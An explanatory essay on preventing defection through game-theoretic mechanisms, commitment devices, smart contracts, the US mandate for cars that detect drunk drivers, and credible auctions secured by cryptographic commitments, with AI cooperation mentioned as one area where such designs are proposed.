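# Making Defection Impossible: Mechanisms, Smart Contracts, Commitment Devices and Verifiable Computation

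## Defection, deterrence and prevention

Defection means acting for one's own benefit at the expense of an agreement or of joint welfare. A seller who takes payment and never ships the goods defects, as does a state that signs an arms treaty but keeps building the weapons it bans. People mostly fight defection by influencing motives, through fines, reputation and upbringing. Another approach leaves motives alone and changes the situation so that a would-be defector can't defect or gains nothing by it. For example, a bank manager can't open a time-locked vault at midnight, even under threat, so a robber has little reason to threaten him. Engineers have long built such arrangements into locks and software. Researchers now propose them for agreements between AI systems, and between the companies and states that build those systems.

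### The dilemma in numbers

Game theory's standard model of defection is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a set of tests for AI agents, use these payoffs, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
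| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Start both players at 1. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, which is enough to fill in every cell.

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore a dominant action, meaning it gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does. Both players follow this reasoning and get 1 each, though both would have got 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting alone.

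The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument for defecting requires each player to know only their own payoffs. Reassurance doesn't help, because a player who fully believes the other's promise to cooperate still gains by defecting. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran the first known experiment on such a game in early 1950, when they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners, whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, to explain the idea to psychologists.

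Good intentions don't remove the problem either, since the payoffs can stand for any goals. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a prisoner's dilemma between two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Each fund values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to the climate, each counts 40,000 units of good done, compared with 30,000 if both clean streets. But a fund that cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate counts 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000.

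In Conitzer and Oesterheld's other example, two AI agents each supply one part of a service and choose its quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the whole service, plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower level, which they split if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 while the other stays at 7 gets 10. The same incentive to go one lower applies at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2. A bonus of 4 is fairly large on a scale of 7, but Conitzer and Oesterheld note that adding quality levels can bring the agents' goals arbitrarily close to perfect alignment without changing the result.

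Some cooperation problems are milder than the prisoner's dilemma. One is the stag hunt, which *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) traces to Rousseau. Two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 regardless, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Cooperation is stable once both hunters expect it, because each does best by hunting stag if the other does. But hunting hare is stable too, and with these payoffs a hunter needs to be more than 75 per cent confident in the other before the stag is worth the risk. Trust can therefore support cooperation in the stag hunt, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma a player who trusts the other to cooperate still does better by defecting.

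Repetition can turn the dilemma into the stag hunt. Skyrms supposes a 60 per cent chance of another round after each one, and a "Trigger" player who cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. With the payoffs in the table above, two Trigger players expect 5 each in total, while a constant defector facing a Trigger player expects 4.5. This makes cooperation an equilibrium, though constant defection by both players remains one too. Some games also do not repeat, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give nuclear war as an example.

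### Four ways to change the game

The prisoners in the story cannot change the prosecutor's terms. Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the Commons*, objected that many real people, such as fishers and herders who share a resource, can often change "the constraining rules of the game" themselves. A mechanism is a set of rules designed to get a chosen result from self-interested participants, and it can change the payoff table in four basic ways.

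A mechanism can remove an action. If it removes "defect" for both players, the only outcome left is mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2. If it removes "defect" for only one player, that player gets 0 while the other gets 3, so neither wants to go first. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a solution they call disarmament, in which the players take turns giving up options and each checks the other's last step before taking the next. Small steps reduce the risk. A player who gives up the option of defecting with more than 90 per cent probability loses at most 0.1 and gives the other player 0.2, so the other player gains little by stopping there. Cooperation is always attainable in equilibrium when players can limit probabilities in this way, but sometimes isn't when they can only give up whole actions.

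Changing the payoffs leaves both actions available. Defecting is better by 1 in either column, so any certain fine above 1 makes cooperation dominant. If inspectors catch only one defector in five, the fine must exceed 5. The money can also go to the victim, as in the contracts that Tewolde and colleagues study. If a lone defector must pay the other player 1.5, both end up with 1.5, and cooperating becomes the better choice in both columns.

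The third change makes one player's action depend on the other's. Suppose Column is bound to cooperate if and only if Row cooperates. Row now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Row cooperates. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) stresses that an unconditional commitment to cooperate would not work, because the other player would defect and take the 3. Something therefore has to connect the two choices. A mediator, a third party that acts for players who delegate to it, can do this by announcing in advance that it will cooperate for both if both delegate and defect on behalf of anyone who delegates alone. Two computer programs that can read each other's code can connect their choices without a third party.

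Revealing actions before they take effect achieves the least by itself. It solves the stag hunt, because a hunter who sees the other set out for the stag gets 4 by joining and 3 by not joining. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who sees the other cooperate still gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating, so disclosure has to be combined with a rule. The simplest rule holds both moves until both are visible and cancels the deal unless both players have cooperated. If no deal leaves each player with 1, a lone defector then gets 1 instead of the 3 in the original table. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, analyse a more general version, in which players credibly reveal what they would have done by default and have agreed beforehand how to act on it. If both reveal that they would have defected, the agreement has them both cooperate instead, and each gets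 2. This depends on the disclosures being credible, because a player who can fake a default can exploit the agreement.

### The power to bind oneself

All four changes restrict somebody. A self-interested player may still accept a restriction, because having more options can hurt him even if he could ignore them. The economist Thomas Schelling explained that this happens because other people react to the options one has. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and a seller who knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then leave him worse off than not buying, so the seller can take $16,000 or nothing. The bet is a commitment device, meaning anything that credibly limits one's own future choices.

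Promises work the same way. Corporations benefit from the legal "right" to be sued, because without it nobody would lend to them. Schelling also mentions trucks with the sign "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control", which protects the driver by making threats against him useless.

Commitment can also do harm. The house buyer used it to take a larger share, and if the seller has meanwhile bound himself to $19,000, there is no sale. Leskelä argues in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that a greater ability to commit would let future AI systems make peaceful agreements more stable, but would also make threats more effective. The buyer's commitment also depends on the third party holding him to the bet, and Schelling saw that the seller could offer that person a modest sum to release the buyer.

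### What "impossible" means

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* distinguishes "soft" commitment devices, which change the incentives for an action, from "hard" ones, which remove the action as an option. Deterrence is soft because it leaves defection possible but penalises it. Structural prevention makes defection impossible or ensures that it has no effect. Cheng (2006) draws a similar distinction in law between regulation by "fiat", which forbids conduct and leaves police and prosecutors to deal with violations afterwards, and structural laws, which constrain behaviour in the first place. A car that will not move for a drunk driver is an example of the structural approach.

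Deterrence can fail where prevention works if the designer misjudges a player's payoffs. In the table above, a designer who assumes that players value lone defection at 3 might set a fine of 1.5 that is certain to be imposed. A player who values lone defection at 4 will defect anyway and pay the fine. Removing the option to defect stops that player too. Deterrence also needs someone to carry out the punishment, and Ostrom warns that monitoring can break down and that an enforcer may fail to enforce after promising to. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's commitments are a form of deterrence in this respect. Observers can detect a breach by watching the game, but the penalty has to come from a court or a damaged reputation.

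Prevention is rarely absolute. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (2025) defines behavioural control by code as measures that "rule out violations (or make them unfeasibly difficult)", and nearly every real case falls under the parenthesis. An army that burns its boats can still retreat if it finds others, and a locked vault can be opened by cutting through the door. Defection is only ever impossible under certain assumptions, and if the designers of a prevention scheme don't state them, the scheme is hard to tell from a deterrent presented as prevention.

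### Hashes, signatures, blockchains and smart contracts

Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations had no simple, universal way to commit themselves. Cryptography supplies something close to one for digital matters, relying mainly on two tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash. A player can therefore publish the hash of a move now and reveal the move later, and everyone can check that it is the same move. The player adds a long random number to the move before hashing, because otherwise the opponent could hash "cooperate" and "defect" and see which one matches. A digital signature uses a pair of linked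 numbers called keys. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key, but forging a signature without the private key would take an infeasible amount of computing. These guarantees assume that the underlying mathematical problems really are that hard and that the owner has kept the private key secret.

A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers. Users sign their transactions, and the computers bundle these into blocks. Each block contains the hash of the one before, so altering an old entry would visibly break every later link. The computers choose the next block by a vote weighted by computing power or deposited money, and the record is safe as long as no one group controls too much of either. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them according to published rules. Two players could each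 deposit money with one, and if only one of them defected, it would pay the other from the defector's deposit without a judge. This works only if the defection is recorded on the blockchain, because the program has no other information unless somebody supplies it. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reports that such devices already coordinate trading programs with between several million and billions of dollars at stake. It also describes a problem known as maximal extractable value, the profit that whoever orders pending transactions can make by choosing their order.

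### Four questions for any such device

A time-locked vault illustrates four questions to ask about a commitment device: what it prevents, what the parties must trust, where defection can move, and who holds an override, the ability to change or suspend a rule that binds everyone else. The lock prevents anyone from opening the vault before the set hour, including an honest manager with an emergency. The parties must trust the clock, the steel and the firm that installed them. A robber can still come back at opening time or rob customers in the street. If the manufacturer keeps a way to reset the clock, the robber can threaten its technician, who now has more power over the vault than anyone at the bank. If nobody can reset the clock, a fault locks out the owners as well as the thieves.

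## Cars that detect a drunk driver and will not move

Unlike a time lock, which needs only a clock, a car that will not move for a drunk driver has to measure the driver, and some of its measurements will be wrong. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has worked with carmakers on such a car since 2008, in a research programme called the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS). In 2021 Congress ordered the agency to require such technology in new cars, but five years later the agency has not issued the rule.

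Drunk driving is a form of defection because the driver gets the convenience of driving home while everyone else on the road shares the risk. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes where at least one driver had 0.08 grams or more of alcohol per decilitre of blood, the usual legal limit, according to NHTSA's report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026). That was about 30 per cent of all US road deaths. Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, credits deterrence through harsher sentences, police checkpoints and publicity with part of a marked fall in deaths over thirty years, but notes that the gains tapered off in the mid-1990s.

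### Measuring the driver

Courts already order many convicted drunk drivers to fit an ignition interlock, which keeps the engine off until the driver blows a clean sample into a tube. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving reports in *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) that interlocks have stopped more than 5.7 million attempts to drive drunk since 2006. The number of journeys prevented may be lower, because three tries by one driver in the same evening can count as three attempts.

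Few sober drivers would put up with blowing into a tube before every trip, so DADSS aims for passive sensors, which need no extra action from the driver. One design draws in air from around the driver and shines infrared light through it. Alcohol absorbs particular wavelengths, so the amount absorbed shows how much alcohol is present. The sensor also measures carbon dioxide, which shows how far cabin air has diluted the breath. The other design shines infrared light into the skin of a finger, for instance on the start button, and analyses the light that comes back. A different approach uses cameras and steering data to infer impairment from eye movements, facial features or drifting in the lane, instead of measuring alcohol.

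The technology is not ready. NHTSA reported in February 2026 that no car in production could passively detect a driver with a blood alcohol concentration at or above 0.08. Several states run test vehicles with DADSS breath sensors, but the driver still has to breathe towards them. Most camera systems on the market monitor for drowsiness and inattention.

### The mandate and its deadlines

Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law on 15 November 2021, orders NHTSA to require technology that passively monitors how a person drives, passively detects alcohol at or above the legal limit, or does both, and that can then "prevent or limit" the car's operation. The final rule was due by 15 November 2024. The Transportation Secretary can extend that deadline by up to three years if no standard would yet satisfy general vehicle-safety law, which requires practicable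 requirements and objective tests.

NHTSA asked the public for information in January 2024 and received more than 3,000 comments. Its 2026 report gives no date for a rule. In late October, *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column hostile to the mandate, reported that there were still no regulations.

Congress has argued about whether to keep funding the rule. In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to cut off the money, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026). In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). The statute's definition covers only a car that reacts to its own driver. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, rejects the suggestion in the nickname "kill switch"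 that an official would turn cars off from a distance.

### Impossibility structures

Rich calls a mandate like this an "impossibility structure", which he defines by three conditions. First, the government imposes it, so a vault that a bank buys for itself doesn't qualify. Second, it makes a crime practically impossible rather than merely unwise. A compulsory device that brakes the car at a red light qualifies, but a red-light camera doesn't. Third, it applies to everyone, without a court first finding that a particular person is dangerous. A court-ordered interlock uses much the same hardware but fails this condition. The driver's conviction justifies that interlock, so requiring one in every car needs some other justification.

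The 2021 mandate comes from the government and covers everyone. Whether it would make drunk driving impossible depends on the rule NHTSA writes, because a car that only slows down still has a drunk driver. NHTSA thinks keeping a parked car from moving would probably be effective, but a car that detects impairment at speed has no obviously safe response, and stopping in its lane could itself cause a crash.

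Rich lists several benefits, starting with preventing harm from drunk driving. Police, courts and prisons also save significant money, since the offence led to more than 1.4 million arrests in 2010. Would-be offenders and their families avoid the consequences of a conviction. Police have less reason to stop innocent people, and drunk driving may come to seem like something people just don't do.

Drivers, however, lose some freedom and privacy, and somebody has to pay for the equipment. Society loses the moral lesson that trials and punishments teach, the rare crimes that do more good than harm, and occasions to argue about whether the law is right. Rich thinks several of these losses are small for drunk driving, because there is no legal right to commit a crime and this one mainly endangers other people. Drunk driving also consists largely of exceeding a blood alcohol limit, which a machine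 can measure. Most crimes depend on intent or circumstances that no sensor can detect, so a device built to block them would stop lawful acts, miss unlawful ones, or both.

### How many sober drivers a good sensor would strand

NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. Suppose every car had a sensor that classified 99.9 per cent of drivers correctly, whether drunk or sober.

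| | Car refuses | Car moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Drunk trips (127 million)** | 126.9 million | 0.1 million |
| **Sober trips (226.9 billion)** | 226.9 million | 226.6 billion |

At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the cars would stop nearly every drunk driver but also strand about 620,000 sober drivers a day. Almost two refusals in three would be mistakes, because sober trips outnumber drunk ones by nearly 1,800 to one. Someone who drives three times a day could expect a wrongful refusal about once a year. NHTSA estimates "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, which looks too low, since 0.1 per cent of 227 billion trips is 227 million. For nine refusals in ten to be correct, the sensor could wrongly refuse only about one sober trip in 16,000. The agency knows of no technology that claims to come anywhere close to even 99.9 per cent.

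This calculation spreads the errors evenly over all sober drivers, which probably overstates how often a working alcohol sensor would stop someone who has drunk nothing, since that person is far below the threshold. Rich separates measurement errors close to the limit from outright malfunctions. DADSS's target precision was 0.0003, so measurement errors would affect only people very close to 0.08, who have been drinking and drive worse because of it. He would set the cut-off slightly below the limit and accept that some people who could legally drive would be stopped. Criminal law usually makes the opposite choice, preferring to free ten guilty people rather than convict one innocent person, but a conviction is more serious than a refused trip.

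Malfunctions are more serious, because they can keep a sober person from getting to work or a doctor. Designers have to choose what a car does when its sensor fails. If it still drives, drunk drivers have a reason to break the sensor.

A wrongly stranded driver can't have a hearing before the car refuses to move, since waiting for one would make the device useless. Rich thinks a hearing afterwards would probably satisfy the Constitution, but it would need a record of what the sensor measured. The same record could show an insurer that somebody regularly drinks at lunch. MADD's *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) responds to the privacy concern by noting that the law doesn't authorise collecting or sharing driver data. That is reassuring about privacy, but without a record a sober driver would struggle to prove that the car was wrong.

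### Bypasses and old cars

Rich imagines a man over the limit who is the only person able to drive his pregnant wife to hospital. Under ordinary enforcement he can drive her, and a prosecutor or court can excuse him later, but a car that won't start prevents the trip. Rich doubts that an emergency button that unlocks the car and alerts the police would work, because drunk people are poor judges of what counts as an emergency, and a sober person with a faulty sensor would have to explain himself to an officer. He adds that a car without exceptions might persuade the husband not to drink that month. This is a lot to ask of people who may never face such an emergency.

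Some drinkers would find ways round the lock, as people have with interlocks. Rich also expects a small shift from alcohol to other drugs, which an alcohol sensor would miss. He sees no other form the offence could take, because there is only one way to drive drunk. But the mandate covers only cars built after the rule takes effect, so for many years people could still drive drunk in older ones. Rich also warns that police may lose interest once the offence becomes rare, which would leave the most determined drunk drivers with less to fear.

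The lock also gives power to whoever can alter it. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, whom Rich cites, argued that "tethered appliances", devices that stay under their maker's influence after the sale, make people's behaviour easier to regulate. A carmaker that can update the sensor's software remotely can correct a fault, but it could also lower the threshold or add location tracking. NHTSA lists cybersecurity among the problems it has to solve before it can propose a rule.

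### The value of being able to break a rule

Better sensors would resolve many of these complaints, but people who think a society needs some disobedience would still object to a machine that never made a mistake.

Architecture can regulate behaviour as law does, an idea associated with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. A speed bump slows drivers without a police officer, and software can block an act without asking anyone's agreement. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, argues that perfect enforcement of this kind would stop legal systems from developing. He compares legal systems to species, in which mutations create variety and the variants that suit their surroundings survive. In law, disobedience and patchy enforcement create the variety, and legislators and judges do the selecting. Many Western countries, for example, stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s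 and 1980s and later repealed them, whereas a machine would have kept enforcing them until somebody switched it off.

Rich gives cases in which people changed the law by breaking it. The US Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage after Mildred and Richard Loving broke it and challenged their convictions. If nobody could have broken the law, there would have been no convictions to challenge. Civil-rights sit-ins also relied on people being able to break the law in public, much as soldiers' ability to refuse orders limits a ruler's power. People may accept a law that is too broad only because they expect the police to apply it loosely. Custers, citing Rich and the legal scholar Timo Rademacher, warns that enforcement can become too effective to seem fair.

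Custers admits some limits to his argument. He isn't proposing a legal right to break the law, and he accepts that most deviations, like most mutations, do no good. The argument also depends on which law the machine enforces. Some critics want drunk-driving laws abolished, but Rich doesn't put those laws in the same class as bans on marriage or speech, and campaigners can oppose the 0.08 limit without driving drunk.

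Custers argues more persuasively that people often can't see who set a technical rule or where to complain, as when an online platform filters posts by criteria that no parliament has debated. Drivers do notice, however, when a car won't start. In the 1970s NHTSA briefly required interlocks that kept a car from starting until the driver buckled up, and after a public outcry Congress barred the agency from requiring them. Opponents of the alcohol mandate have already organised, though no car has had to comply yet.

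### What victims gain, and who gets punished

Preventing drunk driving does far more for the people it would kill than punishing the driver afterwards. A right to test the law by driving drunk would put those people's lives at risk. When the House voted in January to keep the mandate, MADD (2026) spoke for victims, welcoming the vote as a way to prevent tragedies. If sensors in every car had prevented half of the drunk-driving deaths in 2023, about 6,200 more people would have lived. A driver whose car wrongly refuses to move usually has to pay for a taxi or miss an appointment, though occasionally someone could die as a result.

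A sensor also applies the same threshold to every driver, so officials don't choose whom it stops. Police decide where to put a checkpoint, and critics say that they can single out poor or minority neighbourhoods. Race or personal dislike can then influence the decisions of prosecutors and judges. Rich cites expert testimony that checkpoints generally lead to the arrest of about one per cent of the drivers stopped, which means that roughly 99 others are delayed for each arrest. The hypothetical 99.9 per cent sensor would stop fewer than two sober drivers for every drunk one, although a checkpoint usually delays a driver for only a few minutes.

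A sensor would still discriminate, without anyone intending it, if it misread some groups of people more often than others. The rule would also apply to new cars first, so people who can only afford old ones would face police checkpoints for years after wealthier drivers no longer needed checking.

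## The sealed-bid auction and the dishonest auctioneer

An alcohol sensor can measure the alcohol in a driver's body, but many agreements depend on facts that no sensor can measure, such as how much a buyer would pay for a house or how much a village wants a bridge. The people who know these facts often gain by lying about them. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which lying brings no gain. For a long time, economists in the field mostly assumed that whoever administered the rules would follow them.

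The economist Leonid Hurwicz started the field of mechanism design in 1960. He pictured participants sending messages to a centre, where a rule fixed in advance turns the messages into an outcome (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007). In 1972 he introduced the concept of incentive compatibility. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if each participant does best by reporting the truth, whatever the others report.

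### Why honest bidding is safe

The second-price auction passes this test. Each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose Anna values a painting at 100 and Ben at 60. If both bid honestly, Anna wins, pays 60 and gains 40.

Anna doesn't need to know Ben's bid to see that she should bid 100, the painting's value to her. Any other bid can leave her worse off but never better off. Her bid affects whether she wins, but the price she pays depends only on the highest rival bid. If that rival bid is below 100, an honest bid wins the painting for less than it is worth to her. Bidding higher changes nothing, and bidding lower either changes nothing or loses her the painting. If the rival bid is above 100, an honest bid loses, and she could win only by paying more than the painting is worth to her. If it is exactly 100, she gains nothing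 whether she wins or loses. The same reasoning applies to Ben, who could win by bidding 110 but would then pay 100 for something he values at 60.

In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, Anna would gain nothing if she bid what the painting is worth to her. She would like to bid 61, but she has to guess Ben's bid. If she guesses badly and bids 55, the painting may go to Ben, who values it less.

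The second-price rule doesn't stop bidders from colluding. Anna could pay Ben 10 to stay away, then buy the painting for the seller's minimum price.

### A bid of 99

The rules make lying pointless for the bidders, but the auctioneer can still profit from it. Suppose the auctioneer opens the envelopes, sees bids of 100 and 60, and invents a third bid of 99. The price rises from 60 to 99, and Anna's gain falls from 40 to 1. Anna sees only that she won and owes 99, just as she would if a real rival had bid 99, and Ben sees only that he lost.

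Real auctioneers have overcharged winners in this way. Economists usually credit William Vickrey with inventing the second-price auction in 1961, but *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) traces it to an 1893 stamp auction in Massachusetts, and several hundred stamp dealers used it before Vickrey wrote. One former dealer, Jeff Purser, admitted to Lucking-Reiley that he had charged a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot because a bank loan was due the next day. Purser's wife suggested adding to the terms of sale that customers would pay one step above the second-highest bid "unless we need the money". Purser was ashamed and recalculated the invoices.

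Bidders who fear such cheating protect themselves by bidding less or staying away. Herbert Trenchard, a longtime participant in stamp auctions, told Lucking-Reiley that he doesn't mail bids to companies he doesn't trust and tries to bid conservatively in mail sales. Bidders who lower their bids must again guess how much to lower them, as in a first-price auction.

The same problem exists in online advertising, where software auctions off the space on a web page while the page loads. According to *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023), the US Justice Department in effect argued in its 2023 antitrust suit against Google that the company used its privileged position as auctioneer to manipulate ad auctions, harming buyers and users.

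### The trilemma

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) worked out how far an auction can function without trust in the auctioneer. In their model, the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately and may break the rules in any way that no single bidder could detect. They call such a breach a "safe deviation". What each bidder sees could have come from an honest auction with some set of rival bids. An auction is credible if the auctioneer earns at least as much on average by following the rules as by any safe deviation.

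Akbarpour and Li study auctions that maximize the seller's expected revenue. These include a reserve price, below which the seller keeps the item. If each bidder's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, the best reserve is 50, however many bidders there are. No revenue-maximizing auction can have all three properties in this table, and each standard format has two.

| Auction | One round of sealed bids | Honest bidding is always best | Undetectable cheating doesn't pay |
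|---|---|---|---|
| **First-price** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Second-price** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Ascending** | No | Yes | Yes |

Bidders do best to bid their true values only if the winner's price depends on the other bids. In a single sealed round, the auctioneer has read all the bids by the time she sets the price, so she can misreport them to the winner. If the price depends only on the winner's own bid, she can't cheat this way, but bidders then want to bid less than their true values.

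In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. The auctioneer can still invent a rival bidder, but she no longer knows how high she can push the price before the last real bidder drops out. Suppose Ben drops out at 60. An honest auctioneer would sell to Anna for 60, while a dishonest one could pretend that somebody else is bidding until the price reaches 70. But she knows only that Anna's value lies between 60 and 100. The probability that Anna will still be bidding at 70 is three in four, so the auctioneer can expect 52.5, which is less than the certain 60 from selling honestly.

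Mechanism designers can normally limit themselves to rules under which everyone reports honestly to the centre, because such rules can reproduce the result of any others. This is the revelation principle, and it assumes that the centre is honest. Akbarpour and Li point out that when the centre may cheat, full reports give it too much information. The ascending auction works because Anna never tells anyone that she would have paid 100.

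The theorem covers auctions in which only the winner pays, the bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution, and the bidders don't communicate with each other. If all the bidders announced their bids publicly at the same moment, the auctioneer would have nothing to misreport.

Even the first-price auction fails if the seller's cost is private, because bidders can't tell what reserve price she ought to set. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) give an example in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*. Two bidders each value an item at 1 or 2, and a seller with no costs should offer both of them a low reserve. Once the first bidder has offered 1.67, however, she does better by telling the second that her costs are high and the reserve is 2. Half the time he pays 2, and otherwise she sells to the first bidder for 1.67, so her expected revenue is 1.83. Bidders who foresee this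 will bid less, and the seller ends up worse off because she can't commit to the low reserve. An ascending auction or a publicly announced reserve price avoids the problem.

### Making the auctioneer commit

An ascending auction can take too many rounds for an advertisement that has to appear within milliseconds. Major ad exchanges moved from second-price to first-price auctions for transparency, which removed the incentive to bid honestly. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) describes an auction that keeps both that incentive and credibility by adding a second round and cryptographic commitments.

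In the first round, each bidder sends the auctioneer a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the bid without revealing it. The auctioneer forwards every commitment to every bidder. In the second round, the bidders open their commitments, and she forwards the opened bids to everyone. She can still invent bidders, but she must choose their bids before seeing any real ones. A fake bid therefore acts like a reserve price, and the auction already sets the best reserve price.

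She can, however, refuse to open a fake bid. The auction can't halt whenever a bid stays closed, because a lost connection or a saboteur could then stop any sale. Suppose it counts unopened bids as zero, and a single real buyer values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. An honest auctioneer with a reserve of 1 earns 1. A dishonest one commits to a fake bid of 2. If the buyer turns out to have bid 2, she opens the fake and collects 2. Otherwise she leaves it closed and collects 1, so she makes 1.5 on average.

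Ferreira and Weinberg's solution is to fine anyone who leaves a bid unopened and give the money to the winner. With a fine of 1, the auctioneer still collects 2 from the high bidder. She gets nothing from the low bidder, because she either opens the fake bid and loses the sale, or leaves it unopened, collects 1 and pays it back as the fine. Her average revenue falls to 1, the same as if she ran the auction honestly.

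Cryptography thus prevents the auctioneer from changing a bid, provided that she lacks the computing power to break the commitments and can't turn somebody else's commitment into a related one of her own. Only the fine deters her from hiding a bid, and this assumes that very high values are rare enough. If they are, a fine equal to the reserve price is sufficient.

Ferreira and Weinberg also give a case in which no fine deters the auctioneer from cheating. Suppose the chance that a buyer values the item at x or more is 1/x, so that any price brings in 1 on average. The auctioneer commits to a series of enormous, increasing fake bids, then reveals those below the real bid and hides the rest. Each fake bid adds about 1 to her expected revenue, while real bids high enough to trigger a fine almost never occur. If the fine goes up, she raises all the fake bids. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal,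 and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) gives an auction that handles such cases but needs more rounds.

The auction also needs a way to collect the fine from a bidder who may be fake. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) describes a scheme in which every bidder posts collateral in advance. A smart contract computes the result from the opened bids, and the scheme destroys the collateral behind any unopened bid.

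Cryptography can also help a seller who wants to keep her costs secret, since announcing a reserve price may reveal them. In *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) use zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing anything else. The seller commits to hidden rules and proves that bidding honestly is the bidders' best strategy under them. Afterwards she proves that the outcome followed from those rules.

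Another way to stop the operator from cheating is to remove her interest in the revenue. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) extends the trilemma to markets in shared computing capacity, where AI agents might buy services. An operator with no stake in the payments has no reason to inflate them, but any ownership share restores the motive. Suppliers who receive part of the payments can also profit by understating their capacity, which neither commitments nor a disinterested operator would prevent. The operator's gain from invented bids may be modest, at 0.9 to 2.2 per cent of the total value created in the paper's computed test markets.

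### What no rules can achieve

Some aims are impossible even with an honest operator. Gibbard proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) that if a voting rule involves no chance and allows three or more possible outcomes, it can make honesty always the best strategy only by being a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite wins regardless of the other votes. Mark Satterthwaite reached a similar result in 1975. For example, suppose the candidate with the most votes wins, and 45 people favour A, 40 favour B and 15 favour C. If everyone votes honestly, A wins, so C's supporters do better to vote for B if they prefer B to A. Drawing one ballot at random to pick the winner would make honesty safe, but a single eccentric voter could then decide the result.

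This theorem doesn't apply to auctions because money can compensate people for a disappointing outcome and everyone prefers to pay less. In the 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves used the same features to design a way of paying for public goods in which nobody gains by lying about how much they value them. Suppose a bridge costs 100, and three villagers value it at 60, 50 and 20. They build it because the total of 130 exceeds the cost, and each pays the cost minus the total value the other two reported. The first pays 30, the second pays 20 and the third receives 10. However, these payments raise only 40 of the 100 needed.

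A similar shortfall arises in trade between two people. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for an object. Without outside money, no rules can ensure that both join willingly, report their values honestly and trade exactly when the buyer values the object more. This holds whenever the two ranges of possible values overlap and any value within them can occur.

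If a seller values an object at 40 and a buyer values it at 70, the rules could remove any reason to lie by having the buyer pay the seller's reported 40 and the seller receive the buyer's reported 70. An outsider would have to supply the missing 30, which is the whole gain from the trade. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the required subsidy averages about 17 per meeting. Without a subsidy, the best possible rules produce a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. That loses about 44 per cent of worthwhile trades but only about 16 per cent of the possible gains, because the lost trades are the least valuable.

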